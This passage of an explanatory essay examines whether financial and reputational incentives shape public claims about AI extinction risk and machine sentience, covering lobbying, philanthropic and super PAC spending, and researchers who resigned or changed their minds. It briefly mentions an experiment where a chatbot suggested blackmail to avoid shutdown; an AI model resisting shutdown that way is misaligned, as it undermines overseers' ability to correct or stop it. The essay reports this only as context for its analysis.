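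Frightening people is also a risky way to get favourable rules, because the companies can't control what frightened people ask for. In the days after Coxon's resignation, dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. A ban would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than any start-up. The administration and advocates of stricter competition policy criticised the request for an antitrust exemption, and Amodei's essay helped to provoke a lawsuit. If the September warnings were a campaign to win friendly regulation, it had gone badly by the end of the year. That doesn't prove there was no campaign, since companies often make bad plans.

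People who call talk of extinction a "psyop" by AI companies may have interests of their own. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups who wanted AI left unregulated were heavily promoting this accusation. He agreed that well-funded groups were also promoting warnings about AI, and that those groups deserved scepticism.

### Which laws the companies supported

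The companies' positions on laws are better evidence of their interests than their essays are. California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and allowed the state to sue developers whose models caused very serious harm. Most start-ups would never have trained a model that expensive, so the bill would have given large companies little protection from newcomers. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI's opposition is particularly hard to reconcile with the capture argument, because Altman had told the Senate the year before that he wanted the government to license powerful models. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

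In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In November 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had long supported such risk assessment requirements. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so complying cost it little, which fits Karpf's argument. But the companies that had to change their behaviour were other large ones, since start-ups below the revenue threshold are exempt from the heaviest duties. The law may therefore slightly raise costs for Anthropic's largest rivals without keeping new companies out of the market.

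Anthropic's support for limits on exporting advanced chips to China fits a commercial motive better. Chinese laboratories sell cheaper models that compete with Anthropic's, and they need American-designed chips to train better ones. Export controls therefore hold back some of Anthropic's competitors without restricting its own purchases. Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian governments must not be the first to build powerful AI. He could believe that and also see the commercial benefit. His September plan kept the export controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

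His November proposals would be harder on Anthropic. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he asked Congress for speed limits on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan, so the limits would slow the work the company says its success depends on. Competitors with weaker models could also keep working while the leader waited, which would give them a chance to catch up.

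Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless others did, but the six-week delay in training goes somewhat beyond that. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice by that standard, and is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose on everyone.

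## The claim that machine sentience is promoted for money and attention

Some critics say that people also profit from the idea that machines can feel. A being is conscious if it has any subjective experience, such as the sight of a clear sky, and sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad. Digital sentience is the supposed capacity of an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad. A common view in ethics is that anything that can suffer deserves concern for its own sake. If an AI system could suffer, a company that ran a million copies of it and deleted them at the end of the day might be doing something terrible.

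### Promises of machine minds before chatbots

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a detailed early version of the charge in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He studied popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would soon far surpass human intelligence and people would copy their minds into computers and live forever. Ancient Jewish and Christian writers had promised that God would soon defeat evil and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. Geraci read Moravec and Kurzweil as telling a similar story, with evolution and technology in place of God.

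Geraci thought these promises helped bring prestige, as well as public and private money, to robotics and AI. He called them "a strategy for enhancing the social power of technoscientific researchers", because creating an artificial person would show its creator's power. On his blog, Apocalyptic AI (2011), he added that popular science writers can claim a scientific prestige that novelists can't. Andreessen later made a similar point about scientists who confess that their inventions might end the world, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil were promising paradise. If promises and warnings both raise a researcher's standing, then researchers are rewarded for making AI seem momentous.

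Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. Some of his findings fit his thesis badly. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he reported that many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Staff and students at a seminar he held there agreed that such ideas had reached roboticists through science fiction. Thirty percent of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one of the books, but he recruited them through hobby websites, whose readers were probably keener than most.

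Geraci's evidence about money mostly concerns the American government. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, sponsored conferences at which several participants said they hoped to upload their minds. William Bainbridge, one of its programme directors, helped to found a group devoted to that aim. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and Geraci credited advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on nanotechnology. Google and several entrepreneurs later funded Kurzweil's Singularity University, on a NASA campus in California. More than 1,200 people applied for its first 40 graduate places.

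The nanotechnology money is Geraci's most impressive example, but it didn't go to thinking machines, and Congress had more ordinary reasons to want better materials and smaller electronics. Geraci conceded that Western robotics research mostly "does not and cannot depend upon" promises of immortality. He also counted a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as a sign of influence, although most contributors thought the movement's predictions premature or impossible.

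Other readers thought Geraci generalised too far. John Carter McKnight, in a reader's review of the book, accepted the link with government policy but accused him of cherry-picking, for example by treating a tiny minority in Second Life as typical of online gamers. Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, complained that Geraci wrote about "our" religious concerns as if everyone shared the Western story, and left out race almost entirely. Ali suggested that talk of existential risk may itself be a strategy for preserving white dominance. Like Geraci's claim, this is about who benefits from an idea, and it would be at least as hard to test.

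Geraci said he wasn't assessing whether the predictions were true. Most of the *Spectrum* contributors thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away, which now looks much too slow. But nobody has uploaded a mind, and in *Engineering Prophecies* Geraci doubted that better email software or robot navigation would lead to an age of immortal robots. The same books brought the same prestige to the forecast of human-level computers, which has aged fairly well, and to the forecast of uploaded minds, which hasn't.

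### Arguments about consciousness and suspicions about motive

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the best-known modern version of this complaint in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He warned of "seemingly conscious AI", systems that imitate consciousness so well that people believe they are conscious. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Suleyman said he worried most that these believers would soon campaign for AI rights, "model welfare" and even AI citizenship. He wanted developers to minimise the signs of consciousness in their products and to stop chatbots from claiming to suffer or to feel shame or jealousy.

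He can argue this without showing that machines can't be conscious. In a newspaper version, *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), he called that debate a distraction and said that the illusion is what matters in the near term. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft's CEO of artificial intelligence believes advocating for rights, model welfare*, he also argued that seemingly conscious AI "will arise only because some may engineer it". If so, it makes sense to ask what the engineers hope to gain. But a model trained on human writing can also learn to talk about its feelings because people often talk about theirs, and its developers may have to do extra work to stop it.

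The neuroscientist Anil Seth does argue that today's chatbots are very unlikely to be conscious. In a reply to the biologist Richard Dawkins, Seth gave three reasons:

1. People are prone to see consciousness where there is none, especially in anything that uses language. Few people think that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, yet it is much the same kind of system as Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.
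2. There is another explanation for a chatbot's eloquence about its inner life, which is that it has learned from a large share of everything humans have written.
3. Consciousness may not be a matter of computation at all. A simulated hurricane doesn't blow the roof off a real house, and a simulated mind may not feel anything.

The first two explain why a moving conversation is poor evidence of consciousness, but a conscious system might produce the same conversation. The third would settle the question if true, but it is the one experts dispute. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together, so silicon could support one as well as brain tissue does. *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to effective altruism, cites a survey of 166 people at a conference on the science of consciousness. Of those, 67 percent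 said that machines definitely or probably could be conscious, now or in the future.

Other critics of robot rights make a moral argument. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that robots are property, and that people should avoid building robots to which they would have moral obligations. Geraci's *Martial bliss* (2011) also called for an ethics of robotics that emphasises human rather than robot welfare. Someone could agree with either of them and still think conscious machines are possible, and Bryson's advice is most useful if they are.

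Suspicions about motive appear mostly in newspaper and newsletter columns, and they differ. The headline of a Bloomberg column, *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* (Olson, 2026), suggests a deliberate effort to persuade the public. Elgan (2026), in *Is AI conscious?*, mocked Anthropic for treating the question as open and imagined its leaders in robes, chanting before a rack of servers. That would make them sincere believers rather than cynical marketers, so evidence for one accusation would tend to weaken the other.

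### How much money there is

Philanthropists started paying for work on digital sentience in 2025. In Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund invited applications for three kinds of grant. Research fellowships were for people with doctorates or equivalent experience in technical subjects such as neuroscience, and covered a salary, travel and computing. Career transition fellowships paid a stipend to people spending a few months moving into the field. The third kind was for applied projects, including new organisations.

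After that round closed, Longview Philanthropy was still seeking about $2.5 million for proposals it had vetted but could not fund, according to its *Digital Sentience Fund*. *Digital Sentience Fund* gives no total for what the three funders have paid out, though Longview offers details of its grantees on request. The shortfall is less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to AI safety and related programmes in 2025. Even if the consortium had spent ten times the shortfall, that would be less than 5 percent of what the main AI safety funders gave that year.

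Some of Longview's plans fit the critics' description. Besides research, it wants to pay for "careful public messaging", including book tours, and for surveys that test which messages work. It also wants to support Eleos AI, a nonprofit that helps develop welfare assessments for AI models and guidance for their developers, and similar work at New York University. Longview's stated reason is that nobody can reliably tell whether an AI system is sentient. A funder trying to persuade the public that machines suffer would probably not pay neuroscientists to check whether AI systems meet proposed indicators of consciousness, since they may well find that the systems don't.

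This money can't explain where the idea came from. In early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of perhaps a few dozen people working on the most important questions about digital minds, and of little money set aside for them. But more than 1,000 philosophers had already answered a survey about machine consciousness in 2020. Fewer than 1 percent said that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and another 3 percent leaned that way. Nearly 40 percent were inclined to say that some future systems would be conscious, and about 27 percent that none would. The three charities didn't announce their fellowships until five years later, so the hope of getting one is very unlikely to have influenced these answers.

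The money may still matter a great deal from now on, because the field is so small. At $125,000 a year per researcher, $2.5 million would employ 20 people for a year, a large addition to a field of a few dozen. The grants also give recipients a reason to keep the question open, because a convincing proof that silicon can't feel would put most of them out of work. A philosopher with a permanent university post could change subject instead.

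Anthropic's model welfare programme is the main corporate example. The company devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its 2025 report on the Claude 4 models to whether they might deserve moral concern. In October 2026 it announced that its usage policy would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude, a change that came out of its welfare research. The ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, not ordinary frustration or dark fiction.

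### What companies gain from denial and from ambiguity

An AI company has a reason to deny that its products can suffer. It trains a model to behave as the company wants, sells the model's work around the clock and replaces it when a better one is ready. If the model had interests of its own, each of these steps might need a moral justification, and perhaps legal permission. 80,000 Hours also raised the possibility that the methods used to make AI safe could cause suffering, which would be unwelcome news to a company that uses them.

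Yet a product that seems alive may attract more users and keep them longer. Some chatbot services already have devoted customers who conduct friendships and romances with AI characters, and about 18 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought existing AI systems were sentient. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want its chatbot to seem sentient to customers while its lawyers could still deny that it was. It could do this by giving the chatbot a warm personality and putting a denial in the terms of service.

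Suleyman's proposals to make chatbots seem less like people would lose Microsoft some of that attachment. They would also protect it from demands for AI welfare, which could be far more expensive. Anthropic's position is harder to explain by profit alone. Its cruelty ban loses it little business, since few customers would ever break it, and may make Claude seem more like a person. But a company that only wanted charm would have little reason to publish many pages on whether it might be mistreating its main product. Critics and regulators could use those pages against it. A large sacrifice, such as giving up a profitable training method because it might hurt the model, would be more convincing evidence of sincerity.

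### Lemoine and Dawkins

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published its replies, including one that began "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Few experts agreed with him. Google fired him that July, saying he had broken its rules on protecting product information.

Lemoine became famous but lost a well-paid job, a poor outcome for anyone motivated by money. Google also did not advertise LaMDA as the first machine with feelings, as one might expect of a company with more to lose than gain from the idea. However, a company may dismiss an employee for publishing confidential conversations, whatever they are about. Evidence that Google punished the opinion itself would have to include how it treated employees who held the same view but kept its information confidential.

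In *When Dawkins met Claude* (May 2026), Dawkins, who had no employer to offend, described giving the manuscript of his novel to Claude, which he called "Claudia". Its comments impressed him so much that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" In *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, Haggstrom called this the juiciest incident in the debate since the Lemoine affair.

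Most of the attention was unkind. A Gizmodo headline, *The Father of Memetics Has Become a Meme About AI Psychosis*, mocked Dawkins, who coined the word "meme". Mindplex's *Richard Dawkins reflects on AI consciousness* found the reactions overwhelmingly sceptical, with no prominent academic on his side. Gary Marcus accused him of confusing intelligence with consciousness.

Dawkins's friend Jerry Coyne, also a biologist, disagreed more gently in *Dawkins* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He listed three differences between people and chatbots: machines have no subjective sensations, their "consciousness" changes with every new conversation, and ours evolved. The first difference assumes what Coyne wanted to prove. The second seems irrelevant if the question is whether chatbots experience anything at all, since a man who forgot everything each evening would still feel a toothache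 in the afternoon. The third matters only if conscious beings can't arise any other way, which nobody has established.

By November Dawkins was less sure. Asked whether he still believed Claude was conscious, he answered "I don't know" and said he had "perhaps foolishly stuck [his] neck out", according to Hoskin in *Dawkins's leap of faith*. He still wanted sceptics to name something a future machine could do, and Claude did not already do, that would convince them the machine was conscious. One possible answer is that conversation will never be enough and researchers should look at how the system works inside.

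It is hard to see what Dawkins gained. The publicity may have helped him sell an anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene* that summer, but he was already one of the most famous scientists alive, and he lost some of his reputation as a sceptic by writing the essay. He had also written in the same book, back in 1976, that consciousness might arise when a brain's model of the world includes a model of itself, and that computers might become conscious too.

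Scepticism can also bring rewards. Seth's essay *The Mythology of Conscious AI* won the 2025 Berggruen Prize essay competition, and Gardels (2026) praised it as rigorous and compelling in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. An academic journal published 50 commentaries on a related article by Seth. These are normal rewards for a scholar who argues well on a subject of wide interest. They give no more reason to distrust him than a Longview fellowship gives to distrust its holder.

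Lemoine and Dawkins are also unusual cases. Both said that a particular machine was conscious after talking to it, and both made the news because so many people found this absurd. A researcher who says that some future system might be conscious, and that somebody should work out how to tell, can apply for a grant and is seldom ridiculed. Scholars, at least, therefore seem to be rewarded for cautious uncertainty. A bolder claim could be very profitable for companion chatbot companies, whose customers may want to hear that their AI loves them.

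### Why sentience and extinction are separate claims

Critics and journalists often treat machine consciousness and the risk of extinction as a single belief. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen called the idea that we are doomed once AI becomes conscious a common media trope. The connection is understandable, since Macroscopic and Longview fund work on both subjects, and Moravec and Kurzweil predicted superintelligence and digital minds together. In his essay on seemingly conscious AI, Suleyman also dismissed the fear that a system might develop runaway self-improvement or deception without anyone intending it as a "simplistic anthropomorphism".

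But none of the four premises of the risk argument is about consciousness. A system needs abilities and goals to take control of the future, and it could have both without being conscious. Stuart Russell gave the example of a computer program that, judging from its code, will lead to the destruction of the human race. Being told that the program will also be conscious when it runs would not change that prediction. Conscious beings without great ability, such as mice, don't pose this risk. A person can therefore accept the claim of machine sentience and reject the risk argument, or the reverse, although some people, including Hinton, accept both.

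VanRullen described two ways the claims might still affect each other. A conscious AI might be safer, because a being that can feel pain may be better able to sympathise with ours. Alternatively, the computation that produces consciousness may also be necessary for very high intelligence, in which case dangerous systems would tend to be conscious, even though consciousness was not what made them dangerous. Both possibilities are speculative, and the first offers limited reassurance, since people can feel pain and are often cruel.

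The two beliefs can lead to conflicting policies. Risk advocates want people to be able to test, restrict and switch off AI systems. Doing so may harm the systems if they are sentient. But if they are not, giving them rights could make a dangerous machine harder to control without benefiting anyone. Seth gave that danger as a reason to be careful about claims like Dawkins's. 80,000 Hours, which takes both risks seriously, suggested that if controlling digital minds would wrong them, it might be wise to delay building advanced AI until people know how to do it safely for everyone.

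## The case that incentives favour dismissing the risk

Risk advocates admit that some people earn a living by warning about AI, but reply that far more people earn much more by building it. In the strongest version of their argument, anyone who concludes that superintelligence might kill everyone has a reason to want AI companies to slow down or stop, which would cost those companies and their shareholders enormous sums. Many of the people who understand the technology best work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to work for them one day. They therefore have a strong reason to find the danger unconvincing, even if they are honest about what they believe, and their calm is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

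### How the sums compare

Weiss-Blatt's total for philanthropic money is $2.879 billion, and Anthropic was worth more than 500 times that when it listed its shares. Judging by the value of their pledge to charity, its seven co-founders own about $140 billion in shares between them. The average holding, $20 billion, is about seven times Weiss-Blatt's total. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put American revenue from AI at about $41 billion in 2025, and reported that by some measures it had already passed $100 billion in 2026.

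These comparisons oversimplify the imbalance. A company's valuation is an estimate of its future profits, and most of the money that companies raise pays for chips, buildings and staff rather than for arguments about extinction. A person's incentive depends on how much he or she would lose by changing sides. An engineer might receive $5 million in shares if she stays at her company for another two years. If she becomes convinced that her employer is endangering everyone, she must give up the shares or find a reason to stay. A philosopher with a permanent university post who reaches the same conclusion does not face that choice.

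Anthropic's co-founders are also an awkward example for people who warn about the risk, because they are among the richest people in the industry and the company's chief executive says the danger is real. A large shareholding gives its owner a reason to conclude that the company should carry on, but evidently doesn't force him to deny the risk. He can decide that AI is safe, or that it is dangerous and his competitors would handle it worse. Financial incentives therefore favour building AI more clearly than they favour dismissing the risk.

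### Money in the 2026 elections

Political spending is a closer match for philanthropic spending on advocacy, because both are meant to influence government policy. Most of it goes through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support stronger safeguards, with significant backing from Anthropic.

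Leading the Future raised far more money. It announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). But the two sides spent similar amounts in the first half of the year. The table uses figures from Fortune (2026), which counted all the AI super PACs on each side, and from Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project, which tracks the money in each network's three main committees.

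| | For lighter regulation | For stronger safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by about July 2026 | $75.8 million | $9.2 million | Citation Needed |
| Spent by late June 2026 | $22 million | nearly $28 million | Fortune |
| Spent by about July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | Citation Needed |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | over $8.1 million against him | about $15 million for him | Stan |

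Public First's committees had apparently spent more than twice what they had raised. Some of the difference may have come from an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to this nonprofit in February (WYSU, 2026). But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic had barred its money from being spent on elections, so it is unclear who paid for much of the campaigning. Leading the Future also has an affiliated nonprofit with undisclosed donors.

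These figures don't support the claim that industry donors far outspent safety donors in the elections. The money is also hard to divide into "industry" and "safety", because the best-known donor on the safety side is an AI company. Campaign Legal Center calculated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterm elections. That total includes Anthropic's contributions, so a risk advocate can't count all of it as money spent playing down the danger.

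Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily against candidates who favoured regulation and supported friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future's main target in 2026 was Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's law on AI safety and was running for Congress. The $8 million spent against him gives other politicians an incentive to keep quiet about AI, whatever they think of the danger. The contributions show that donors want to avoid restrictions, but they don't show that donors are paying people to deny the risk, because someone can oppose state AI laws and still think superintelligence is dangerous.

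The spending also achieved less than donors or critics expected. Bores lost, but to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found from federal records that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Over the election cycle, the two sides together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of what crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Critics who infer influence from the size of a budget, whether Leading the Future's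 or Coefficient Giving's, should consider these results.

### What Bengio and Hinton said about changing their minds

People who own no shares may still resist the risk argument, because accepting it would mean that their life's work might do terrible harm. Bengio gave the clearest description of this by a leading researcher when he recalled "looking the other way" as he read Russell's book in 2019. His account is believable partly because it was embarrassing to admit that he had avoided a conclusion for emotional reasons, and he had nothing obvious to gain by doing so. The conclusion was painful to accept, and according to Alexander, Bengio said in 2023 that he regretted his life's work.

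Hinton attributed his change of mind to new evidence and didn't say that he had been protecting his self-image. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had previously thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner, as Lichtenberg recounted. He put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 percent. He said he was leaving so he could speak freely, which makes his case better evidence that a job can restrict what people say than that it can distort what they believe. Anyone who judged opinion inside Google by its employees' public warnings in early 2023 would have missed the concerns of one of its most worried scientists.

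Both men changed their minds even though their reputations depended on deep learning at least as much in 2023 as in 2019. AI systems had become much more capable in that time. If pride or affection for their work biased them, it delayed their conclusion but didn't prevent it. Nobody can say how long the delay was, because the same evidence might have persuaded an unbiased researcher at about the same time.

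Their accounts are also a poor guide to researchers who remain sceptical. A researcher who is still avoiding the argument probably doesn't realise it, and outsiders can't tell them apart from one who considered it carefully and found it weak. Bengio's confession makes it more plausible that LeCun has a similar bias, but LeCun could have that bias and still be right about how machines behave.

### Yampolskiy's list and the comparison with tobacco

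Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, tried to explain why so many clever people reject the risk argument. He described an "obvious conflict of interest" among people whose careers, funding, prestige or stock options depend on unobstructed AI development. Such people, he wrote, reasonably fear that any concession could lead to higher safety costs, a moratorium or a ban. Several of his other explanations concern ignorance: some sceptics come from unrelated fields, some are experts in AI but not in its safety, and some have met only weak versions of the argument. He also listed biases that don't depend on money, such as the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself.

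Yampolskiy compared the AI industry with tobacco companies, which told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". But in making the comparison he named no AI researcher who had done anything similar. The closest he came to evidence about particular people was an anecdote about an earlier paper he had co-written on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI. Some senior researchers, whom he didn't name, contacted the authors because they worried about how the paper might affect the development and funding of AI research. They evidently cared about funding, but we can't tell from the anecdote whether that affected their view of the danger.

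The comparison with climate denial is also flawed because people who reject climate science disagree with most climate scientists, whereas Yampolskiy himself wrote that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. He also wrote of a broad consensus "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", but agreement within that community partly reflects who chooses to join it. He thought it difficult for a sharp mind to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. Anyone who starts from that assumption will look for ignorance or bias in every sceptic, even one with good objections. To his credit, he acknowledged that he would benefit if AI safety flourished, and suggested asking scientists from other fields to judge the evidence.

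Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes whose work Yampolskiy drew on, gave a more careful warning in 2018. He separated intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves another goal, such as preventing regulation. Tobacco companies had used politicised scepticism in the 1950s. Baum thought AI companies might do the same about superintelligence, and might do it better, because many of the experts best able to settle the question would be building the technology. The uncertainty would also be harder to resolve, since nobody can safely experiment on a system that might destroy humanity. And some of the companies own the search engines and social networks that people would use to look for answers.

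Baum was describing a possibility. In 2018 he found no sceptics running advertising campaigns and only hints of political motives. He discussed the psychologist Steven Pinker as a possible case, but said he knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives. He said the theory that Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the danger to protect Facebook's business might be "just conjecture". He also cited a survey of 45 projects that aimed to build AI with general intelligence, only two of which dismissed concerns about risk. That is surprising if builders have an overwhelming reason to deny the danger. Baum himself suggested that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise how green they are. If the same incentive can lead companies either to deny the risk or to express concern about it, knowing that the incentive exists doesn't help much in identifying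 who is insincere.

Since then the industry has built the kind of political operation that Baum said was missing. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and other technology figures have called AI safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. These are mostly arguments about policy and motives, not attempts to cast doubt on the science. The tobacco comparison would be much stronger if internal documents showed executives planning to spread doubts they didn't share. Hinton and Coxon have both said that people in the companies are more worried than they admit in public, but this is testimony about other people rather than documentary proof.

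Yampolskiy also repeated Baum's suggestion that people might reject the idea of superintelligence because a machine that outperforms them would threaten their self-worth. A guest on the Lex Fridman podcast gave nearly the same explanation for eminent scientists' fear of AI. If a threat to self-worth can explain both fear and denial, it gives no reason to trust one side more than the other.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

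Risk advocates have better evidence about particular people when someone is willing to give up money to issue a warning. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked $2 million in equity by refusing to promise not to criticise the company. He then started a nonprofit to warn about the risks, and Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity after its terms for departing employees became public that May. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the money is still better evidence of his sincerity than whether he lost it, because he made his decision before OpenAI backed down.

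Coxon gave up a less certain sum, because none of his Anthropic shares had vested. He had worked there for only four months, and he told Axios that employees must stay for six before any shares vest. He would have started to receive his in November 2026, the month the company went public. Axios gave no value for the shares, but Alexander thought they were likely to be worth millions. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he gave up an AI researcher's future salary as well. Axios noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested.

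He still holds OpenAI equity, which his post would have made less valuable if talk of extinction damages AI companies, or more valuable if it works as advertising. A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought his message was less useful than it could have been, but said that giving up the Anthropic shares shielded him from the charge that he stood to make millions.

### What people may gain by leaving

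Sceptics reply that money is only one kind of reward. Coxon's post received more than 115 million views, and few researchers aged 27 ever get that much attention. A former employee of an AI company can also find work in the safety movement. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI might escape human control. By 2026 he had appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders and in a documentary trailer with 5.8 million views on YouTube.

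Audiences may also reward more frightening warnings. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce AI safety content and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, less than 0.5% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in 2025, but it could matter a lot to an individual video creator.

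The researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AI with general intelligence, made the most detailed case against Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He objected to the popular picture of Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by what he saw at work. In 2021, Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics. The college had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from the Good Ventures Foundation. Goertzel called the exact figure online gossip, because the records no longer seemed to be public. He also noted that Coxon hoped to do public advocacy like that of Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project.

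If Goertzel is right, Coxon probably worried about AI before he joined either company. That makes his resignation weaker evidence about what he saw there, since his existing beliefs may have shaped how he interpreted it. But the earlier worry also makes him look more sincere, as the 2013 transcript does for Amodei. Goertzel thought Coxon's fear seemed "heartfelt". A $20,159 scholarship is also a weak financial motive for giving up shares that may have been worth millions.

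Fame is harder to compare with money, partly because nobody can count on getting it. Similar posts by Leike and Sharma had reached far fewer people, so Coxon had no good reason to expect such an audience. Someone who quits gives up a fairly predictable income for a small chance of becoming famous. That chance may attract a few people, but it is a poor general explanation of why researchers leave.

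Working in the safety movement can also encourage people to soften their message. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that many safety advocates risked being "too cozy" with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. Advocates who hope to work at Anthropic, or who rely on donors with Anthropic shares, may prefer proposals that the company would accept. If so, someone whose job rewards warnings that AI is dangerous could still have a reason not to say that Anthropic should stop.

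### Sceptics without shares, and people on both sides with them

Another good reply from sceptics is that many academics reject the risk argument without having any obvious financial stake in AI. Baum conceded that most of the sceptics he described in 2018 didn't appear to have industry ties. The claim is difficult to check because nobody has published a list of which academics own AI shares, but the arguments of Melanie Mitchell or of Müller and Cannon seem unlikely to be attempts to protect an investment.

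Academics may still have a professional interest in playing down superintelligence. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that failed, and in 1973 a critical report led Britain's Science Research Council to cut its support for the field sharply. Researchers who remembered such cuts had a reason to discourage talk of machines that would surpass humanity. Baum thought this motive was weaker during a boom, when AI researchers could easily find jobs. Their caution also came partly from having seen confident predictions fail, which gave them good reason to doubt new ones.

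LeCun has a much more direct stake. His $3 billion company is trying to build AI around the world models that he says today's language models lack, so he gains if investors believe that current methods will run into limits. Those limits are also one of his main reasons for doubting that superintelligence is near. His claim that machines won't want to dominate us is less closely tied to the company's success, although any AI company would find it convenient. He also made that claim long before he founded the company, in a Facebook post, quoted by Yampolskiy, which argued that there was no reason to build such drives into machines. But LeCun was working for Facebook at the time, so he had a commercial interest then too.

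Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warns about the risk, has a financial stake in rapid AI progress. OpenAI fired him from its safety staff in 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he predicted human-level AI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards, and warned that losing control of superintelligence could be catastrophic. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which bought shares in companies that would benefit from an AI boom and managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. The fund does well if AI advances quickly and investors notice, so he has a financial interest in promoting his prediction that powerful AI is close. But that interest conflicts with the most cautious response to the prediction, a strict pause, which would probably hurt the fund.

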